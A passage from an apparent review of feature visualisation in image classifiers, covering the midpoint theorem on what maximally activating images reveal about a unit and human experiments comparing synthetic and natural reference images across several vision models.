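Both functions increase throughout, from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so they share all four facts. But $f_1$ stays below 0.01 until $x$ reaches 0.99 and then rises steeply, while $f_2$ has already reached 0.99 at $x=0.01$. At $x=0.5$ their values are about 0.005 and 0.995, so any prediction a decoder makes there is wrong by at least about 0.5 for one of them.

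The error is also large when averaged over the whole interval. The mean of $f_1$ is 0.01 and the mean of $f_2$ is 0.99, so any set of predictions is wrong by at least 0.49 on average for one of the two.

Suppose $x$ measures how closely an image resembles a perfect dog's ear. Then $f_1$ responds only to a perfect dog's ear, while $f_2$ is active for practically every image. Both would get the label "dogs' ears", which would be right for both if it meant only that nothing activates the unit more. As a description of how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, the label would be badly wrong for $f_2$ and not much use for $f_1$.

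Geirhos and colleagues also considered a question easier than predicting the activation itself, which is whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. They proved that no decoder can guarantee a correct answer for every input. The same pair of functions shows why, because at $x=0.5$ one is near the bottom of its range and the other is near the top.

A synthetic image also doesn't show whether a unit is ever active in practice. In Xiao and Kreiman's test of the goldfish unit, a synthetic image raised the activation well above 50, while none of the photographs reached 50. A second unit that output the goldfish unit's activation minus 50, or zero if that was negative, would stay at zero for all of those photographs. Any image that maximises the first unit would also maximise the second, so a researcher could produce the same image for both.

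### Which units the theorem covers

A person inspecting a unit knows more than the fact that it computes some function. They know, for example, that it is part of a trained neural network. Much of the paper is about whether such knowledge helps.

| What one knows about the unit | What this means | Can a decoder guarantee less error than the midpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It could be any function | No |
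| It is part of a neural network | It consists of weighted sums and simple cut-offs | No |
| The network fits its training data as well as possible | The data themselves could be anything | No |
| It is piecewise affine | It slopes evenly within each of several regions, as in networks built from ReLUs | No |
| It is monotonic | Raising an input value never lowers the activation, or never raises it | No |
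| It is convex | A straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph | Perhaps: the proved minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half |
| Its slope has a known limit $L$ | The activation cannot change faster than $L$ allows | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is affine, with several inputs | It is a weighted sum plus a constant | Only for some positions of the extremes |
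| It is affine, with one input | Its graph is a straight line | Yes, with no error at all |
| It is constant | It never changes | Yes, with no error at all |

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are piecewise affine and monotonic, so a large enough ReLU network can compute either of them exactly, which accounts for several rows. For the row about training, the proof uses data constructed for the purpose. The inputs are spread evenly over the interval, and each input $x$ has the label 1 with probability $f_1(x)$, or with probability $f_2(x)$. A network that fits such data perfectly computes the corresponding function. A trained network can therefore behave this way, but the proof doesn't involve photographs or anything like them.

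Convexity is only a partial exception, because it narrows the possibilities at inputs far from the maximum but hardly at all close to it. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its lowest and highest points. Geirhos and colleagues show only that the error may still be as large as a quarter of the range, and they leave open whether a decoder could keep it that low. No decoder can guarantee this. The functions $f_1$ and $f(x)=x$ are both convex and share both extremes, but at $x=0.99$ their values are 0.01 and 0.99, so a decoder given only the extremes must be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

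A limit on the slope is more useful. If $f$ runs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and its slope never exceeds 1, it must be a straight line, so the extremes determine it completely. With a limit of 1.5, its value at $x=0.5$ must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. With a limit of 2 or more, the midpoint bound applies in full.

Ordinary image classifiers probably don't come near such a limit, since adversarial examples show that their slope is steep in places. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic and natural images produced more similar activations in a ResNet-50 trained to resist such examples than in an ordinary network, and a photograph even activated some units slightly more than the synthetic image did. This fits the theory, though it doesn't show that people can predict those units better.

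The affine case with several inputs is the most instructive, because it depends on a choice that researchers make when they synthesise an image. Take an image of two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units:

$$g_1 = 0.01 + 0.99\,x_1 - 0.01\,x_2, \qquad g_2 = 0.99 + 0.01\,x_1 - 0.99\,x_2.$$

$g_1$ depends almost entirely on the first pixel and $g_2$ almost entirely on the second. Both reach their maximum, 1, when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum, 0, when the colours are reversed. But on an all-white image, $g_1$ is 0.99 and $g_2$ is 0.01. The maximising image therefore does not show which pixel a unit mainly responds to, just as an image containing both a bird and a branch does not show which of the two a unit responds to.

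This happens because the only limit on the image is the range of each pixel, so a pixel with a weight of 0.01 goes to its extreme just as one with a weight of 0.99 does. Under Erhan and colleagues' limit on the image's overall magnitude, the best image would be a picture of the weights, with a clear difference between 0.99 and 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such a constraint can make an affine unit fully predictable. Constraints can therefore do more than make an image legible, but units deep in a network are not affine and have no comparable guarantee.

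The theorem's four facts concern synthesis, but the argument also applies to natural exemplars. Two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near them. A list of top images therefore reveals little about the unit's other responses, unless something else narrows down what kind of function the unit computes.

### The best input need not be typical

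In the examples so far, the viewer's mistake is to assume that other inputs behave like the best one. The best input can also look unlike the inputs that the unit detects, as with Huszár's grey square, which Leavitt and Morcos discuss in their critique. This happens, for geometric reasons, with every kind of image that has many pixels.

Let each of the $d$ values in an image vary independently around grey. Measure them as deviations from grey, in units of their standard deviation, so that grey is 0 and each value has a variance of 1. The probability density of an image $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, which is greatest at $x=0$, the plain grey image. But as Jones, in *The unintuitive nature of high-dimensional spaces*, shows, the expected squared distance from grey is

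$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\,x_j^2 = d,$$

so a typical noise image lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, and $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$. The distance also varies very little. Nearly all noise images of this size lie within 2 units of 388, and practically none lie anywhere near 0.

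Noise images lie far from grey even though grey is the most probable image. The density at grey is higher than at a typical noise image by a factor of $e^{d/2}$, or roughly $e^{75{,}000}$, but there is so much more room at a distance of 388 than near the centre that the noise images end up there. *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* (Huszár, 2017) compares the distribution to a thin shell of soap around an empty middle.

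A unit whose activation follows the density therefore peaks at plain grey, although the images it receives in practice look like static. Huszár adds that if neighbouring pixels varied together, the images would be soft, cloudy patterns instead, but the most probable image could still be the same grey square. So a unit that detects static and a unit that detects cloudy patterns could have the same best input. Neither function is contrived, since each detects a recognisable kind of image.

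The example requires that the activation follows the density. A unit whose activation instead peaks at a distance of about 388 from grey would respond to static in much the same way, but its best input would look like static. The first unit responds more strongly to plain grey than to noise, so calling it a noise detector makes sense only if plain grey images hardly ever occur among its inputs.

In the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, synthetic images look quite unlike the photographs that activate the same unit. Commenting on these pictures, Huszár says the difference is to be expected and is no reason to give up an interpretation based on the photographs. He also points out that people learned to see from typical images and have never seen a most probable one, so they may not know how to interpret it. On this view, a mismatch between the two sorts of image is weak evidence about what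 the unit detects.

### How an unmodified network processes synthetic images

These results show that synthetic images could mislead. To test whether they do in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues took measurements on Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units across the layers as a photograph of a cat does, such as units that respond to paws.

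They used output units, because there is no doubt about which class each of those should detect. Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about eighteen hundred years of computing, so they drew ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each, with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer, they compared the activations produced by two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two images rank the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then put the result on a scale between two baselines:

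$$s = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the average correlation between photographs and synthetic images of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. For cats, $s=1$ means that the synthetic images resemble photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and $s=0$ means that they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes, such as pizza, do.

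$s$ was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network processes synthetic images differently simply because they are unusual. They repeated the baselines with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to none of the network's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing still produced much more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph of an ordinary class did. An unfamiliar subject is therefore not enough to explain the result, though synthetic images may be more unusual for the network than any photograph.

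Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That seems right if "how" means the intermediate steps between input and output. There is little reason to trust a synthetic cat to show which textures and parts the network combines to recognise a real one. The result does less to undermine the modest claim that the output unit responds to cats, since synthetic and natural cat images both activate it.

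The measure is also rather strict. It compares a layer's activations value by value, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them, covering every channel at every position. A synthetic image with eyes and fur scattered across it may activate the right channels in the wrong places and so score badly. Photographs of the same class differ in layout too, but probably not as much. The experiment covered only one older network, the units of one layer and one way of synthesising images. A method like VITAL, which matches the activations of photographs in several layers, would presumably do better, because it optimises something close to what the test measures.

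A visualisation could do better on this test and still mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a cow. Suppose a unit responds to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The network would process the image much as it processes the photographs, so the test would not reveal that the cow is irrelevant. Natural exemplars can mislead in the same way, and they pass the test almost by definition because they are natural images.

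### How much the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the pictures may still be useful for the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues describe feature visualisation as a useful tool for analysing what a network represents, and they hope their results will lead to more reliable versions.

The paper also explains why the theorem is consistent with experiments in which people shown synthetic images predicted a unit's responses better than chance. A person's way of interpreting the images may happen to suit the unit being tested. The theorem implies that another possible unit would have the same images but make that person's predictions wrong, and nobody can yet tell from the images which of the two units they came from.

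How much this matters depends on how often training produces functions like the counterexamples. Geirhos and colleagues argue that these are very simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, not contrived ones. That is fair, but a function can be easy to learn and still seldom arise from training on photographs. The proof does not establish how often such functions arise, as they acknowledge. They leave the question as an open problem that would require a much better understanding of what training produces from realistic data.

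Geirhos and colleagues tried once to connect the theory with ordinary units. If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, units whose behaviour is closer to linear should be easier for people to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they ran gradient ascent from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most strongly and recorded how sharply the direction of ascent turned between steps. Units with less turning at the start had better scores in an earlier experiment with human subjects, with a rank correlation of $-0.36$. The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps. A different measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (a correlation of 0.02). Since the result depends on the measure and the number of steps, it is at best a hint, and Geirhos and colleagues call it very preliminary.

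A more practical reply is that careful researchers look beyond the extremes. *Feature Visualization* notes that synthesis generally gives only one extreme example, and *Curve Detectors*, a study of units that respond to curved lines, examines one unit's activations across a whole dataset to see how often and how strongly it is active, and how far below its threshold it is the rest of the time. This would distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$, since one is almost always near zero and the other almost always near its maximum. The methods described earlier that replace the single best image with a sample also show more than one point of the function, though mostly points near the top.

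Looking at the whole range of activations is consistent with the theorem because it supplies the extra information the theorem shows to be necessary, at least for inputs like those in the dataset. The disagreement between critics and defenders is therefore smaller than the title *Don't trust your eyes* might suggest. On the conference poster for the paper, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend visualisation for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them. In the paper, they say researchers should always combine visualisation with other methods, including natural exemplars.

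They give firmer advice to anyone inspecting a network they didn't build, such as a regulator, because whoever trains a network can alter its visualisations with almost no change to its behaviour on ordinary images.

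## Human experiments: synthetic against natural images

The midpoint theorem leaves open how well people can predict the activations of units in trained networks. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this by showing people images that strongly activate a unit and asking them to predict how strongly it would respond to new ones. Earlier studies of this kind had asked people to predict a network's final answers, not the activations of units inside it. The researchers included photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images, and were surprised to find that people predicted more accurately with the photographs.

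### The forced-choice task

In each trial, a participant sees a set of reference images, which are meant to explain the unit, and two query images. One query activates the unit strongly and the other activates it very little. The participant chooses the query they think activates the unit more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

In the standard layout, nine images with very high activations appear to the right of the queries and nine with very low activations to the left. Some participants said that if one query clearly belonged with the images on the left, they chose the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later criticised the task because people can do better than chance by elimination.

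The queries were always photographs, because the researchers wanted to know how well people understand a unit's response to real inputs. They made the choice easy on purpose, to find the best performance the images could support. The strongly activating query came from roughly the top 110 of 50,000 photographs for the unit, and the other came from the bottom 20.

Choosing between two extremes is much easier than predicting an activation. Suppose that the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ from before both increase as an image looks more like a dog's ear. A person who always picks the more ear-like photograph will be right every time for both units, although for almost all images $f_1$ is close to zero and $f_2$ is close to its maximum. So a perfect score would show only that people know which of two very different images activates the unit more. They could still be badly wrong about how the unit responds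 to ordinary photographs.

### Photographs beat synthetic images

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. They answered questions about 45 channels from nine layers of Inception V1, with synthetic reference images, natural reference images or none. The synthetic images came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, including its extra term that rewards variety.

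Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 per cent with natural ones. Without references they did little better than guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and reported being very confident much more often.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied how many references people saw. The same group then repeated the basic comparison online, with 130 people for each type of reference and nine of the original channels. This repeat appears in Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

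| Experiment | References shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory experiment | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment | One high | 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat | Nine high, nine low | 65% | 84% |

The gap was ten points in the first experiment and 19 points in the other two that used a full set of references. The laboratory scores for photographs hardly changed, while those for synthetic images fell by ten points. The units and participants differed between the experiments, so it is hard to say why, but 82 per cent is probably a generous estimate of how well synthetic images work.

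Synthetic images were still informative, since people did better than chance with them in every version. For a few units, they were a better explanation than photographs. For one late-layer channel in the first experiment, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images, but only four did with photographs. For another channel, the numbers were reversed. With only ten answers per unit, such cases may partly reflect luck.

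Borowski and colleagues also looked at what made some units hard for participants. Often the reference images had little in common, what they shared had no everyday name, or the decisive feature was a small detail such as an eye. One channel in an early layer seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The photographs made this obvious, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

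### Experts, lay people and hand-picked units

The second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people, who were told only that a computer program had "favourite" images. The experts did not do significantly better. This suggests that inspecting units on a large scale does not require specialists, at least if the task is to compare images. Writing a correct label for a unit, or deciding whether the unit is a fault, may well require more knowledge.

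A common suspicion is that researchers publish feature visualisations for the units with the nicest pictures. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were picked because they looked especially easy to interpret, and most of these came from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on them than on random channels, but the difference was not significant for either type of reference. Pooling the two types gave a significant effect ($p = 0.035$), which Borowski and colleagues describe as small. With only nine hand-picked channels and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

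Opinions about the synthetic images varied far more than one might expect from the scores. Before the main trials, participants rated how intuitively a set of synthetic images explained photographs that activated the same unit. Some found them intuitive and others did not, and the average rating was about neutral. A few said the synthetic images were exhausting to interpret.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

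The main argument for synthesis was that it shows what causes an activation, not that it helps people recognise similar photographs. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the photographs that most activate a unit show baseballs, but its synthetic image suggests that the unit responds to stripes. Someone who understands the cause should be able to predict what happens when it disappears, and Zimmermann and colleagues designed a second task to test this.

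The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square with sides 40 per cent as long as the image's. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. In the example given in the instructions, the photograph showed a dog and a water bird, and the reference images showed bird-like shapes. The correct choice was the copy in which the square hid the dog and left the bird visible.

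The experiment covered 18 channels of Inception V1, two from each of nine layers. Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions and answered 18 questions each:

- nine synthetic images
- nine natural images
- a mixture of five natural and four synthetic images
- nine natural images, blurred except for the region that activated the unit most
- no references.

The two lead researchers also did all the trials themselves, to see how well people who knew the task thoroughly could do. The times in the table are for the online participants, and the scores are from the published version of the paper by Zimmermann and colleagues.

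| References | Online participants correct | Lead researchers correct | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67% | 73% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66% | 70% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 s |

All four types of reference helped the online participants significantly, but only by six or seven percentage points, and no type helped significantly more than another. Synthetic images therefore gave people some information about causes, but showed no sign of the special advantage their defenders expected.

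People could get 60 per cent right without references because the photographs contain clues. A square over an empty blue sky, for example, is unlikely to affect a unit much. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two rules that ignore the unit. One was to choose the copy in which the square covers less of the main object, and the other was to choose the copy in which it covers the more uniform region. Each rule was right 63 per cent of the time, only about four points below people who had nine images to explain the unit.

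People shown natural images also scored 67 per cent, so these images give little more help than synthetic ones in finding the part of a photograph that matters. Even the blurred condition, which pointed people to the most important region in each of nine photographs, did not help them more with the next photograph.

The equal scores do not rule out a small advantage for either type of image, because the uncertainty on each score is about three or four points either way. The task may also limit how well anyone can score. A large square cannot isolate a small cause, and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations, which tended to make those trials harder. Even the people who designed the task reached only 73 per cent. Scores also varied widely between units. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored below chance on another, whose references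 had no obvious common feature.

### Why photographs did better in the first task

Variety is the only explanation for the photographs' advantage that the experiments tested directly. Nine photographs of different scenes might show what a unit responds to more clearly than nine similar synthetic images. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because people also scored higher with photographs when they saw only one reference image, by 73 to 65 per cent. It may be part of the explanation, since going from one high-activation image to the full set of 18 raised the score by 18 points for photographs and by only seven for synthetic images. However, some of that gain came from the low-activation images rather than from variety among the high-activation ones.

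Another possible explanation is that the queries are photographs too, so a participant can pick the one that looks more like the reference photographs without forming any idea of what the unit detects. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the question as which central image is more similar to those on the right. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a program that does the task this way, measuring how similar each query is to each of nine strongly activating images and choosing the query with the closest match. The paper reports that this approximates human judgements well. People may reason differently, but the program shows that the task can be done without a label for what the unit detects.

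Borowski and colleagues anticipate the objection that using photographs as queries gives photographs an unfair advantage as references. They reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to use photographs as queries, but it doesn't explain why photographs are the better references.

The occlusion task offers some indirect evidence that the advantage of natural images came from overall resemblance. In that task, both queries are copies of the same photograph, so neither resembles the references much more than the other does, and the advantage disappeared. The comparison is loose, however, because the task left so little room for any type of reference to outperform the others. A better test, which neither study ran, would use both synthetic and natural queries with both types of reference. If each type of reference worked best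 for queries of its own type, resemblance would be a likely cause.

Synthetic images might also do worse because they differ so much from the photographs on which the network was trained. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs in most of its layers, so the images may show something that has little to do with its ordinary responses. Alternatively, the images may be accurate but too strange for people to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants who saw synthetic images agreed with one another relatively little, and suggest that people use familiar images more consistently. This fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

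Borowski and colleagues' synthetic images also almost always produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. Stopping the synthesis early brought the activations down to the same level, but the resulting images had little contrast, showed almost nothing recognisable and looked no more like photographs. Matching the activations is therefore not enough to make the two types of image comparable.

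### More natural-looking synthetic images

If distance from photographs is the problem, synthetic images that look more natural should help people more. Fel and colleagues tested this with MACO, their method that gives an image the frequency content of an average photograph. They used the occlusion task with output units for 19 classes, such as "peacock" and "hot dog", in three networks. In a pilot study, people without reference images were right 83 per cent of the time, because the square that lowered the unit's activation less usually covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

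In an experiment with 174 participants, people gave significantly more correct answers with MACO's images than with no reference images or with images from the older method in *Feature Visualization*. The older images did not help significantly. The choice of synthesis method therefore matters, so a poor result for one method should not count against all of them. But MACO's images differ from the older ones in more than their frequency content, so it isn't certain that their more natural look made them useful.

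Görgün and colleagues ran a smaller occlusion study of VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs. Their 42 participants answered questions about nine units in a ResNet-50 and were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the older method. If each person saw each method three times, they gave 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL led MACO by only eight answers. The study had no group without references, so it is unclear how much of the high scores came from the photographs alone.

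Neither study included natural reference images, so neither can show whether better synthesis has closed the gap. Borowski and colleagues tested a network published in 2015 with a synthesis method published in 2017, so their scores are better treated as historical results than as estimates for current systems. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) has since extended the first task to nine models.

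## Human experiments: harder questions and newer vision models

Borowski and colleagues tested the units of only one network, GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested whether people find larger networks, or networks trained on more images, easier to understand. They found no evidence of this. Scale could have helped for two reasons. In a network with more neurons, there is less need for each one to respond to several things. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people use too.

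### Nine models and no gain from scale

The study applied the same forced-choice task, with natural or synthetic reference images, to nine models. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B each appeared in two versions, one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other trained with the CLIP method on 400 million images with text. A third version of ResNet-50 was trained to resist adversarial examples.

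For each model, the researchers drew 84 units at random and collected 30 answers about each unit. In all, more than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these answers passed the checks for careless responding.

With natural references, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Few of the differences between models were significant, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Neither more parameters nor 400 times as many training images visibly changed the average score. Large-scale training may have changed which layers people understand, since scores rose towards the later layers in both CLIP models but in none of the others.

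The study could have missed a small benefit, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose the number of units to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. But later evidence also counts against the idea that scale helps. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used a program that imitates human answers to score the interpretability of 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The most interpretable units scored similarly across models, which differed mainly in how many of their units were close to uninterpretable.

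Natural images also gave higher scores than synthetic ones in all seven models where Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared the two. They left out the two vision transformers because the available synthesis method for such networks relied on adding strong noise to the image, which they regarded as little better than a random search. For the other models, they adjusted the settings separately for each unit because GoogLeNet's settings did not suit the rest. They also required every set of synthetic images to activate its unit at least as strongly as the best photographs.

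The ResNet-50 that resists adversarial examples came closest to being an exception. Its synthetic images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that the noise in such images comes partly from the network, but natural images still helped far more. The advantage of natural images is therefore not limited to GoogLeNet. However, the synthesis method was essentially the one from 2017, so the result does not show how well images made with MACO or VITAL would have worked.

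People's confidence was also a less reliable sign of a correct answer with synthetic images. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost all models when the references were natural, but for two models at most when they were synthetic. Someone who relies on synthetic images may therefore have no good way of knowing which units they have understood.

### Less extreme query images

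All these scores come from questions about images with extreme activations. The query images came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs, and the strongly activating query was always among the top 200 or so for its unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme queries. They took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating query from the corresponding low percentile. The reference images stayed as extreme as before.

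The first of these steps is larger than it sounds. A photograph at the 99th percentile is much less extreme than one from the top 200, because nearly 13,000 photographs in the training set activate the unit more strongly.

With natural references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, which the researchers tested on ResNet-50, accuracy was close to chance at the only harder level they tried. The text of the published paper implies that this level was the 99th percentile, but the paper's graph key and another version of the paper give the 95th. Even at the 95th, one query image activated the unit more strongly than 95 per cent of photographs did, and the other activated it more weakly than about 95 per cent did. People who had nine synthetic images for each end of the range could still hardly tell which query was which.

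This matters to anyone who uses a label to describe a unit's ordinary responses. The range between the 1st and 99th percentiles contains 98 per cent of photographs, and people who understood the unit's general behaviour should easily distinguish an image near the top of that range from one near the bottom. The results suggest that people learn what the most extreme images look like, and that this knowledge is of limited use for the rest. By the midpoint theorem, such a gap is possible for some units, and here it appears in units produced by ordinary training.

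A good score on the easy questions also does not identify the units that people understand more generally. People scored lower on almost every unit as the queries became less extreme, but the size of the drop was largely unrelated to the unit's score on the easy questions. An auditor who kept only the units with the clearest exemplars would still not know which of their labels apply to ordinary images.

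The harder test would arguably be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else lower down, because the reference images would then have no bearing on the queries. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel examined the activation distributions of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth hump for each, with no separate peaks at the ends. They concluded that the easy and hard queries probably reflect the same kind of behaviour.

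That is not quite conclusive, because a unit could respond strongly to cat faces and moderately to cars without producing two visible peaks. But in that case the exemplars would show only the cats, and the test would have exposed a real weakness in them.

A better objection is that the images in harder queries differ less in activation, so even someone with a correct label would make more mistakes. If a unit detects dogs' ears, the photograph at the 85th percentile may contain only something faintly ear-like. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both mistaken ideas about the unit and the difficulty of applying correct ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two. But both lead to the same errors for someone who wants to predict the unit's behaviour.

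### Answering by elimination

Colin and colleagues argue that even the scores on easy questions overstate what people understand, because people can use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the queries. In one trial from the nine-model study, these references made it obvious that the unit was not a corn detector, but it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common.

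To measure how much this helps, they repeated trials for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them would be right half the time. Participants were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32.

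The original scores are not directly comparable because the two models have different baselines. In the nine-model study, people scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses the ranking, with ViT-B/32 more than 26 points above its baseline, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 had 40 points of room above its baseline and ViT-B/32 had about 46. As a share of that room, the gains are 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and roughly 57 per cent for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control experiment is therefore better evidence that small differences between models mean little than that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

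Whether elimination counts as cheating depends on what the score is meant to measure. Knowing what a unit does not respond to is knowledge of its behaviour, and it helps people predict activations. But elimination doesn't show them how to label the unit, and the task cannot distinguish people who could label it correctly from people who could not.

Elimination might also have contributed to natural images' advantage, since a weakly activating query is easier to match with other photographs than with synthetic images. It cannot explain all of the advantage, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating image, so that they could not use elimination.

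### Neurons and learned directions

The units in the nine-model study were individual neurons and channels, many of which are probably polysemantic. People may do badly on such units because the units are poorly chosen, rather than because the images are poor explanations. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with learned directions in three experiments with 481 participants. The experiments used ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network.

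For each of 80 neurons per model, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of the neuron's whole layer in a table $A$, with one row per photograph. They then looked for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx Z D^\top$$

Each of the ten columns of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how strongly each direction is present in each photograph. They kept only the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the forced-choice task for either the neurons or the directions.

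People recognised the common pattern more reliably for the learned directions than for single neurons in every experiment, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 only when people judged directions. Its directions combine more neurons than VGG16's do, so judging it by single neurons puts it at a disadvantage.

Each direction represents only the most common pattern among a neuron's top images. It may be clear partly because it omits the other things the neuron responds to, which an auditor would also have to inspect. Sparse autoencoders did not show the same benefit in an exploratory test by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, whose program found no systematic difference between the original units of a vision model's layer and the latents of two kinds of autoencoder. The evidence for learned directions in vision models is promising but not yet consistent.

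### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues (2026) stopped asking participants to choose between two images. They took sparse autoencoder latents from the last layer of six vision transformers and selected those that contributed most to a classifier's predictions on a common set of photographs. Units selected this way are more closely tied to the network's output than randomly selected ones.

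Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five models, which are all about the same size.

For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine natural exemplars, and a heatmap for each exemplar showing where the latent responded. Everyone saw the synthetic and natural images together, so the study does not compare the two.

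In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the latent to respond. The score depends on where the clicked spot ranks among all the pixels of that photograph's heatmap. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

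A click on the strongest spot scores 1, one on the weakest scores 0, and one on a spot of average strength scores 0.5. Suppose the latent responds only in a small area, so that 80 per cent of pixels are below average. A click on a spot with a stronger response than 90 per cent of pixels then scores 0.75.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.5 only if half the pixels were below the average. In the example just given, random clicks would average 0.35. The scale therefore somewhat underrates latents that respond in small areas. Since models with such latents did best, this flaw does not explain the ranking.

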